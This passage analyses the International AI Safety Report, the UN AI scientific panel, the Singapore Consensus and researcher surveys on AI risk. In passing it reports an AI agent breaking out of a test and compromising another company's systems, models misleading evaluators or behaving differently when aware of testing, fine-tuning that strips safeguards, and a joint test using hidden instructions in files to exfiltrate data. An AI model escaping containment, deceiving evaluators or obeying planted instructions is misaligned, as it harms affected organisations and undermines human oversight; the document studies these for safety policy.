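The US government did not publicly explain why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The government may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international arrangements, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation looks more likely because, that February, the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's appointment of a scientific panel on AI, although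 the panel had not yet written anything. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Still, the United States had commented on drafts of the report, which it would have had little reason to do if it objected only to international reports in general.

The change may also be less sudden than it seems. Bengio's team finished writing the 2025 report while Joe Biden was president and published it nine days after Donald Trump took office, so American support for it is weak evidence of the new administration's views.

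It is unclear what a government contributes by supporting the report. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as "backed by" the advisory panel. But the panel gives only technical feedback, and the disclaimer also covers the supporting governments. Formally, then, the United States withdrew a nominee and a signature.

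The practical loss was small. Many of the writers and advisers still worked at American universities and research groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, as they had in 2025, and so did OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list of reviewers. The symbolic loss was greater, because the report is meant to give governments a shared understanding of AI, and most of the leading developers are American. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". China stayed on the panel, but the 2026 list of company reviewers includes no Chinese developer, while the 2025 list had one, Zhipu.

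Line-by-line approval would have let the United States delay the report or bargain over its wording. Because the report did not need such approval, Bengio could publish on time, but a government that has never approved any of the text also gives up very little by leaving.

### Objections to the scope, the authors and the evidence

The simple reply to Seoighe's complaint about the tone is that the governments asked for a report about risks. Each edition states that it doesn't try to assess all of AI's benefits, and in 2025 the team added that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications. These points answer the charge of bias better than they answer Seoighe's worry about the impression a policymaker would take away from more than a hundred pages of possible harm.

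His request for broader coverage had a mixed result. The 2025 report has chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. The 2026 report has no separate chapter on any of these. The team limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those from the most advanced systems, and added the chapter on human autonomy, which covers companion chatbots and over-reliance on AI. Bengio explained the narrower scope by saying that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest.

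The first reason is sensible for a team with limited time. But discrimination by AI is not settled either. The interim report calls it an "unsolved problem", and the 2025 report notes that no definition of fairness is universally accepted. The narrower scope also makes the work of AI ethics researchers less visible. The 2025 report, backed by 30 governments, covered their subject, but the report a year later covered much less of it.

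A reader might also question the choice of authors. Bengio, who chooses the report's writers, signed the Statement on AI Risk and co-wrote the *Science* paper. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead for the first two reports, also co-wrote that paper, as did four of the interim report's senior advisers (Russell, Song, Yao and Zhang). Since 2025 Bengio has also led LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. The 2026 report lists this approach among many possible remedies for misalignment. That is hardly an abuse, but it shows why the report has rules about disclosing interests.

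The best reply to this objection is that the reports' contributors include sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on all three reports, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the two full ones, are known for a book that attacks exaggerated claims about AI. Other advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who works on technology and inequality. A team whose members all expected a catastrophe would probably not have written that some experts find loss of control implausible. But the chair can reject the sceptics' advice, and the disclaimer means that being named in the report doesn't imply agreement with it.

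Companies raise a similar problem, and Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited their evidence for the next report because they had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on reducing risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 report and eighteen reviewed the 2026 report. Their comments are probably useful, since companies know things about their own models that nobody else does, and the writers can reject what they suggest.

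The evidence is uneven. The 2024 rules allow high-quality sources without peer review because the field moves so fast. Some of the most important results about new models come from the companies that sell them. The report marks references from companies with an asterisk, but readers still can't see what a company chose not to publish.

The team has been fairly open about these limits. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in a well-known software engineering test. But they also cited an analysis in which up to 35% of the models' text overlapped word for word with the test problems, a sign that the models had seen them in training. They warned that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came from a few studies, mainly in laboratories.

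### The United Nations panel

Bengio expected the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to cover the broader issues. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve for three years, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They must publish a report every year. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

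The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027. The United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's team had already published two full assessments of the risks, so the claim to be first depends on the word "global" and on the inclusion of opportunities.

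The UN panel's range is much wider. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in society, such as health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management and governance of AI

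Several of these subjects are ones Seoighe had wanted in Bengio's report or ones Bengio's team dropped in 2026. But the UN panel also covers the science and security of AI, so the two bodies overlap as well as complement each other.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI differ most in how their members are chosen. Yoshua Bengio appoints the report's writers, while the General Assembly voted on the panel's members. Countries that were not at the Bletchley Park summit therefore had a say in the UN panel, and may find it easier to accept its findings. The vote also gives opponents of the panel, including the United States, something more specific to object to.

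Agreement between the two reports would be weaker evidence of consensus than agreement between independent reports, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's central problem is also the evidence dilemma: policymakers need evidence before they regulate AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may have too little time left to respond. Bengio said at the launch that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned instead about who is in charge of the technology, and said she did not expect the forces now behind AI to deliver its promised benefits.

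The panel presented its findings in Geneva. The United States attended only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its representative, a White House science adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

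## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* listed gaps in researchers' knowledge but did not turn them into a programme of work. A group that met in Singapore in April 2025 tried to do that in the Singapore Consensus, and a second meeting in 2026 led to a revised edition. The Consensus addressed researchers and funders directly, so it had a better chance of changing academic work than a one-sentence statement did.

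### Drafting the first edition

The planning committee of eight worked with five writing coordinators, who included committee member Max Tegmark and two staff members of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The sources listed in *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) include the *International AI Safety Report*, the agendas of three AI companies, lists from Britain's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST, several academic surveys, and the *Science* paper.

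More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025, and the committee sent its draft to all of them. Song and colleagues published the revised text on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. The participants could correct and extend the draft, but they had little time to rethink it.

The attendees were an unusually mixed group. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff also came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, and non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US federal government.

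The participants spoke only for themselves. The drafters wrote that they tried to bring together "points of broad consensus", but they did not report a vote. A participant who thought one of the topics was useless could still be listed as a contributor. The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar principles, by contrast, required 90% support for each principle.

The position the participants supported was also fairly modest. Song and colleagues wanted to demonstrate "substantial consensus" that certain areas of technical research are important, which is easier to agree on than the risks themselves. Tegmark and colleagues quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on how widely experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI, and concluded that researchers needed better ways to assess that likelihood. People can support that conclusion whether they find loss of control implausible or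 expect it to happen.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical work on general-purpose AI. It leaves out policy research, although it stresses that technical solutions are not enough to make AI safe.

### Risk assessment, development and control

Risk assessment, one of the 2025 edition's three areas, is about finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. One of its problems is how an outsider can test a company's model when neither side fully trusts the other. The auditor's copy of the model might be stolen, and a company that sees the test questions in advance can train the model to pass them. Tegmark and colleagues therefore wanted a double-blind arrangement, in which the auditor has no direct access to the model's parameters and the company doesn't know which tests the auditor is running. They thought this was technically possible, but nobody had worked out how much access each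 kind of test requires, and much of the engineering remained to be done. A computer security specialist could work on this without having trained a language model.

Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Here the Singapore Consensus reuses the 2015 agenda's distinction between building a system right and building the right system. One problem in this area is finding lasting protections for models that anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can then train it further on harmful examples. In several experiments, dozens of extra training steps were enough to undo the protection.

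Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use, to keep it behaving as people want even when something unexpected happens. The hardest problem the Singapore Consensus lists is how people can keep authority over a system that is more capable than they are and might resist correction.

### Would competitors gain from sharing?

Companies and countries competing over AI have a reason to keep their research secret. Tegmark and colleagues argued that some safety research is an exception. They called it an area of mutual interest, meaning research or information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about accidents. A safety improvement gives either manufacturer little advantage over the other, while a crash can make passengers afraid of flying in any aircraft.

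Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on how an accident at one company affects the others. Suppose company A finds a flaw in a safeguard that its rival B also uses. If A says nothing, B has a 10% chance of a serious incident in the next year. If A tells B, the chance falls to 4%. An incident at B would frighten customers and lead to stricter rules for everyone, which would cost A $50 million. Sharing is worth 6% of $50 million, or $3 million, to A. If sharing costs A $1 million in staff time and lost secrets, A still gains $2 million.

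Suppose that the incident would also drive B's customers to A, bringing in $70 million. A would then gain $20 million overall. By sharing, it would give up 6% of that, or $1.2 million, and still pay the $1 million, so it would be better off not sharing. Competitors therefore gain from sharing when an accident damages trust in the whole industry, but not necessarily when it mainly damages one company.

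Recent events suggest that AI accidents affect the whole industry. In September 2026, more than 20 countries backed a call for control of the most advanced AI models, whoever makes them. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that the call came amid alarm about an OpenAI agent that had broken out of a test and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's competitors may therefore face new rules partly because of the incident.

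The danger of helping a rival is greater between countries. The Singapore drafters supported their claim about mutual interest by citing *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Mindermann. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether four kinds of joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They found two kinds comparatively safe: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols such as a common definition of an AI incident. Joint infrastructure and evaluations looked harder. Testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, may involve national security information.

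Yet the Singapore drafters cited this paper in support of cooperation on "risk evaluations" as well as verification and standards. Elsewhere, they conceded that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues also did not examine the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so their paper is evidence that some sharing would carry little risk, but not that competitors would benefit from it.

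Their best historical example does involve a profit. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Applying the same two conditions to proposals from the Singapore meetings gives mixed results:

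| What competitors could share | How they might gain | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that remove dangerous material from training data | No developer needs the material, and filters are easy to pass on | Very little |
| Reports of incidents | Each learns from failures it has not yet had | Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | A cautious company need not lose customers to a reckless one | Any company can abandon the threshold |
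| Tests for dangerous abilities | Each receives early warning of a common threat | The tests may reveal secrets or help a rival |

The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* gave thresholds as a key example of what competitors could set together. But by 2026 the drafters noted that some companies had revised their safety frameworks when they crossed earlier thresholds. An agreement on shared thresholds probably needs someone to enforce it, as in aviation, where public authorities investigate crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to.

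The 2026 edition defines areas of mutual interest more cautiously, as work on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks", and adds an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This definition is easier to defend, but it gives companies less reason to collaborate, because a project with little downside may still not be worth the effort.

### The 2026 edition

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition. They met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the text came out in July. The committee grew from eight members to 14 and kept all the original ones. Contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the Chinese participants in 2025 had come mostly from universities and research institutes.

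The drafters called three research priorities critical in light of the past year:

- Preventing misuse and limiting the damage it does. Criminals were increasingly using AI for cyberattacks and to make sexual abuse images. New models had also raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws before attackers use them.
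- Making downloadable models safer. The drafters estimated that these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability in question. Developers of closed models can block dangerous requests or suspend a user, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
- Testing and overseeing AI systems that undermine oversight. When Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model so often remarked that it was in a test that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Developers had also begun to use AI to oversee other AI, so their own staff might struggle to understand how the oversight worked.

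Reported protections for downloadable models became more durable within a year. In 2025 the drafters reported protections that failed after dozens of training steps, and in 2026 they cited methods that held out for several hundred. They also cited an experiment in which researchers removed texts on biological hazards before training a model. That model was over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than models with protections added after training. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't measure progress exactly, and several hundred steps is still a low barrier for a determined attacker.

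The new edition also has a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with little supervision. The drafters thought that doubts about agents' reliability and security were holding back their use. With input from leading developers, and with reference to rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, they set out ten principles for managing the risks:

- Design and development: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
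- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- Operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Least privilege, for example, means that an agent should have only the access it needs. An agent that books flights might need a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but not its owner's entire email archive. Traceable identity means that other people can find out whose agent they are dealing with.

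These principles are more useful to companies that want to deploy agents than to researchers looking for a topic. The companion report identifies some open research problems, especially where many agents interact, but it moved the Singapore Consensus some way from a research agenda towards a guide to good practice.

### Societal resilience becomes a fourth area

In 2025 the Singapore Consensus covered societal resilience in one paragraph, the last subsection of the section on control. Tegmark and colleagues suggested research on strengthening economic, biological and information security against disruption by AI, how institutions could adapt to more autonomous systems, and how to respond quickly to incidents. In 2026 resilience became an area of its own, alongside risk assessment, development and control.

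The drafters reasoned that incidents of misuse and malfunction had become more common, which showed that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. If some attacks will succeed whatever developers do, hospitals and power companies need to be able to withstand them. This is especially true of attacks that use downloaded models, because the developer can no longer intervene.

But part of the expansion is existing material moved to a new heading. The new area has three parts, and the one on monitoring the wider use of AI had its own subsection in the control area in 2025. Incident response also had an entry there. The new material includes questions about how to measure the effect of AI on AI research inside companies, and what kinds of institution could keep order among agents that trade and negotiate. It also includes a call for more AI tools built specifically for defenders.

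Bengio and his co-authors had already listed resilience in the 2024 *Science* paper, so the drafters were giving an existing topic more prominence after a bad year. This is a reasonable way to revise an agenda, and a funder can compare the two editions to see how the contributors' views were changing. The drafters did not say how much resilience research they wanted, or what researchers should do less of to make room for it.

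### A list without a ranking

Song and colleagues described a key goal of the 2025 conference as "identifying and prioritising" areas of research. The drafters did much more of the first than of the second:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the problems | No | Calls three priorities critical, without putting them in order |
| Estimates costs | No | No |
| Names who should do the work | No | Rarely, mostly by assigning tasks to companies and governments in general |
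| Drops topics | Leaves out policy research and narrow AI systems | Leaves out the same, and removes several headings without comment |

The 2026 edition also has a note for policymakers that covers seven areas of concern, from cyberattacks to mental health. For each area, the note lists the research that experts judge most urgent, roughly 35 items in total. It does not rank the items, so a funder who can afford only three has no guidance on which to choose.

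The contributors' disagreements may explain this. The 2026 drafters reported in their conclusion a high level of agreement on priorities, but admitted that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if "priorities" means topics that deserve attention. More than 100 people can agree to add a topic much more easily than they can agree that one topic matters more than another, particularly when some of them work on one of those topics.

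The same difficulty makes it hard to drop a topic openly. Several subjects that had their own headings in 2025 no longer have one in 2026, including the science of measuring AI risks, ways to stop competitors from copying a closed model by training on its answers, and targeted editing of a model's knowledge. The drafters did not announce these changes, and an overview in the 2026 edition still gives model editing as an example of the research to come. The heading for "model organisms", deliberately flawed models on which researchers test safety methods, is also gone. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues had cited a survey that found too little research on these, but the 2026 edition does not explain why the heading was removed.

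O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct criticism in *Expert Survey*. They called the Singapore Consensus and similar overviews high-quality, but pointed out that none tried to rank research directions. They argued that without a ranking, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories or the current fashion.

They then tried to produce a ranking themselves. They divided technical research into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew about for importance and tractability, each on a five-point scale. Importance was whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of a disaster with more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, with a maximum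 of 25.

Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the average would have been 4.67 and the score 19.8. The area would then have ranked third, behind tests for knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and tests for deception. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 experts, of whom 53 rated at least one area. Since people rated areas in which they had expertise, the scores may also reflect specialists' enthusiasm for their own work. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as a rough guide.

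Unlike the Singapore Consensus, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues gave funders a list of eight areas that experts thought very important but unlikely to progress much with $10 million, including parts of computer security and attempts to understand in depth how models work. Because these areas probably need more money, a small foundation might reasonably avoid them and a national research agency might choose them.

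IMDA representatives defended the 2025 edition in *Strengthening global AI Safety* as "not merely a list of ideas". They saw it as a shared roadmap and a common language for countries that want to work together, and as a way to encourage universities to take up advanced safety research. A broad, unranked list can do some of this. A professor of computer security who has never worked on AI can look up double-blind testing, find definitions of the main terms and follow the references. An official who wants to start a safety programme can show that experts from both China and the United States consider the subject important. But if the official then receives separate proposals on testing, downloadable models and employment, the text supports all three without ranking them.

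The opposite view is that the drafters mainly recorded what researchers were already doing. This is likely given their method, which favoured topics that were already in somebody's agenda. The criticism was largely justified in 2025, but the 2026 drafters were more willing to make judgements, including three that a funder could act on. They wrote that the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images was comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt it. They thought that research on AI's effects on society was greatly neglected. They also questioned the practical value of research into models' internal mechanisms, one of the most popular kinds of safety research among academics.

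### Incidents that known methods could have prevented

The 2026 summary states that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". The body text is more cautious, stating that established techniques such as monitoring and testing with simulated attacks could "likely" have prevented some incidents. It does not count or list them. One example it discusses is software that makes fake nude images of real people. Most reputable developers of closed models already had safeguards against such requests, but some commercial providers lacked effective ones.

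The document calls for more research, but inventing a better safeguard may not help if a company doesn't use the ones that already exist. The contributors acknowledged that scientific progress might not be the main bottleneck, and wrote that market incentives alone had failed to prevent harms that researchers had predicted for years. They called for standards, accountability and laws that require companies to report more, although research on policy was outside their scope.

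The one research question they drew from the problem was why organisations fail to apply available safeguards. Scholars of management or industrial accidents are better prepared to answer this than most machine learning researchers. The admission also complicates the argument for resilience. Some harm occurred because prevention is difficult, and some because companies didn't try hard enough. In the second case, stricter enforcement might be cheaper than preparing all of society for the consequences.

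### Joint tests and other follow-up

National AI safety institutes have cooperated in the way the Singapore drafters recommended. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity.

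In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked their verdicts. The testers repeated the tasks in nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how well these models did.

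The exercise fits the Singapore Consensus well, because the 2025 drafters had asked for better evaluations and the 2026 drafters asked for safety tests in many languages. At least seven contributors to the 2025 edition also worked on the exercise, including the two IMDA staff members who had helped coordinate the writing. But Seah and colleagues didn't mention the Singapore Consensus when they explained the exercise's purpose and design, and they traced their method to an earlier joint test.

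The institutes' joint testing also began before the document came out, so they would probably have continued it without the document. Their network had already run a pilot test when Bucknall and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025) dates another result of the network's cooperation to 11 February, almost three months before the Singapore Consensus came out. The EU's AI Office was taking part in the third test by 17 July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

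Singapore's own safety institute, Singapore AISI, makes a closer connection on its web page for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), which covers an exercise in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. The page also describes the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, though this may only be a notice about a related publication. Singapore had organised an earlier challenge of this kind by the time the IMDA representatives wrote their defence of the 2025 edition.

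The most specific parallel is with the proposal for shared incident reports. At an online meeting with other countries' leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international trial of incident reporting. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he too compared AI with aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as accidents. Countries would begin by agreeing on categories of incident and on what information to share, which Bucknall and colleagues had identified as necessary. A month earlier Tan Kiat How, a minister in Wong's government, had called for common ground on evaluations, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness", as Lee reported.

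Neither politician credited the Singapore Consensus in the reported remarks. The government may have taken the idea from the document, or it may have already held the idea and helped put it there, since IMDA staff worked on both editions.

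## How much agreement the documents show

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) has the word "consensus" in its title, and Bengio and colleagues also used the word to describe their *Science* paper, but the names on a document can't establish that most experts agree with it. Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide, and they suggest that most researchers accept some of the documents' claims and are badly split on others.

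### What a list of names leaves out

Suppose someone publishes a statement about AI risk with the signatures of 300 researchers. If the organiser asked 400 people to sign, 75% of them did, but if the organiser asked 10,000, only 3% did. The published list would look the same in both cases because it shows how many people signed but not how many were asked.

A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people refused to sign. Suppose 300 people sign a statement. If 10,000 were invited, some of the other 9,700 may have objected to the text, while others were busy or never opened the email. The true level of agreement among those invited could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. If only 400 were invited, it must be between 75% and 100%, so the 100 who didn't sign leave much less uncertainty.

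These ranges assume that everyone who signed agreed with the text, but the interviews with pause-letter signers show that this assumption is unreliable. If a third of the 300 signed for some other reason, only 200 agreed, and the lower limits fall to 50% and 2%. Vague wording makes the problem worse, because people who disagree can each interpret the text to fit their own views.

Even 75% agreement among 400 people could mislead, since organisers tend to start with people they expect to say yes. A fair figure requires asking a whole field or a random sample of it. AI Impacts found contact details for around 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The Statement on AI Risk had just over 350 signatures on its first day, less than 2% of that number, and some of the signers were not AI researchers. The researchers who did not sign may well have agreed with the statement,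 but the list does not show whether they did.

### The same people on several committees

The documents' drafters overlap. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee had co-written the *Science* paper: Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. The other two were Max Tegmark and Luke Ong, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Andrew Yao, who had also co-written the paper, joined in 2026, so its co-authors held seven of the 14 seats on the enlarged committee.

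Five people worked on the paper, the interim *International AI Safety Report* and both editions of the Singapore Consensus: Bengio, Russell, Song, Zhang and Sören Mindermann.

One reading is that a small group has been repeating itself. Its members wrote a paper, advised on or led an assessment, and then used both as sources for an agenda. Treating the three documents as separate confirmations partly means counting the same opinions three times.

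These people may instead have kept appearing because they are recognised experts. Anyone looking for eminent computer scientists with an interest in safety would probably have invited several of them. The overlap was also much smaller outside the committee. Among the more than 100 other contributors in 2025, only Mindermann and Jeff Clune had co-written the *Science* paper. Four of the six people who joined the committee in 2026 had contributed to the first edition, so contributors from the wider group could later join the committee.

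The second reading explains why the organisers chose these people, but it doesn't make their agreement independent. The overlap does little harm when a funder wants a competent list of research problems, but it matters much more when somebody cites the documents together to show how widely scientists agree.

Some groups are thinly represented. Every member of both Singapore committees came from an organisation in North America, China or Singapore, which left out Europe, Africa, Latin America and India. The wider lists of contributors are more varied, and the 2026 list includes an Indian government official, but all of them include few critics. Yann LeCun is not among the *Science* authors or the Singapore contributors, and neither are any of the four researchers who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The largest missing group, though the least conspicuous, is ordinary machine learning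 researchers who have never worked on safety and whom nobody thought to invite.

### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

AI Impacts asked that group directly in October 2023, five months after the Statement. The results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025). They invited everyone they could contact who had published at the six venues in the previous year, and 15% took part.

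Worry about extinction extends beyond the people who sign statements. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines eventually outperform people at every task. The survey also asked three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

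About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Respondents most often said that the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Fewer than half of respondents favored the slowdown that the pause letter had demanded. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

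Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. In the survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024 preprint), forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task varied widely, but only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the timing.

Agreement was strongest on research. In 2023, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did. AI Impacts had asked similar questions before, so the answers can be compared over time:

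| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | Not reported | 48% | 38% |

The 2022 survey ended in August, before ChatGPT and before the Statement. Nearly all the growth in support for safety research had therefore happened by then, and the share of researchers who saw a substantial risk of disaster fell over the following year. This is fairly strong evidence that the Statement did not persuade large numbers of researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 respondents from those two had much the same opinions as everyone else.

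Support for safety research also doesn't mean that researchers want to do it themselves. Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A professor with that view could sincerely sign a statement and continue their current research.

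### Who did not answer

Critics thought the extinction figures were too high, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. In the worst case, if 38% of the 15% who responded put the chance of disaster at 10% or more and everyone who didn't respond put it lower, only about 6% of the whole group would hold that view.

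That case is very unlikely, because most people did not know what they were declining, unlike someone who reads a statement and refuses to sign it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents were paid, which should have attracted some people with no interest in risk. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was the same 5%.

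The answers are still poor forecasts. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every *task* almost 70 years before machines could do every *job*, although the two should arrive at about the same time. Because small changes in wording affect the answers so much, the surveys are better evidence of researchers' level of concern than of how much concern is warranted.

The survey also had some ties to the drafters. Jan Brauner, one of its two senior authors, co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey. But the anonymised answers are public, so anyone can check the analysis.

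AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human baseline. So the best available figures for AI researchers are three years old, and opinions may have changed a lot since then.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why estimates of existential risk differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the final sample of 111 were academics, with smaller numbers from industry and AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

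The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that its owners could turn off if it misbehaved. The other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group was more cautious about when, or whether, to build human-level AI.

About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is real but exaggerated. A mild statement can therefore win wide agreement from people who disagree about more specific ones.

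Field also measured how well respondents knew some basic safety concepts:

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The abstract reports that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which overstates the ignorance, because 21% is the share who knew the idea fairly well or better.

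Because the least concerned respondents also knew these concepts least well, Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Specialised terms are also often unfamiliar to people outside the relevant subfield. In this sample, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, an established topic in machine learning.

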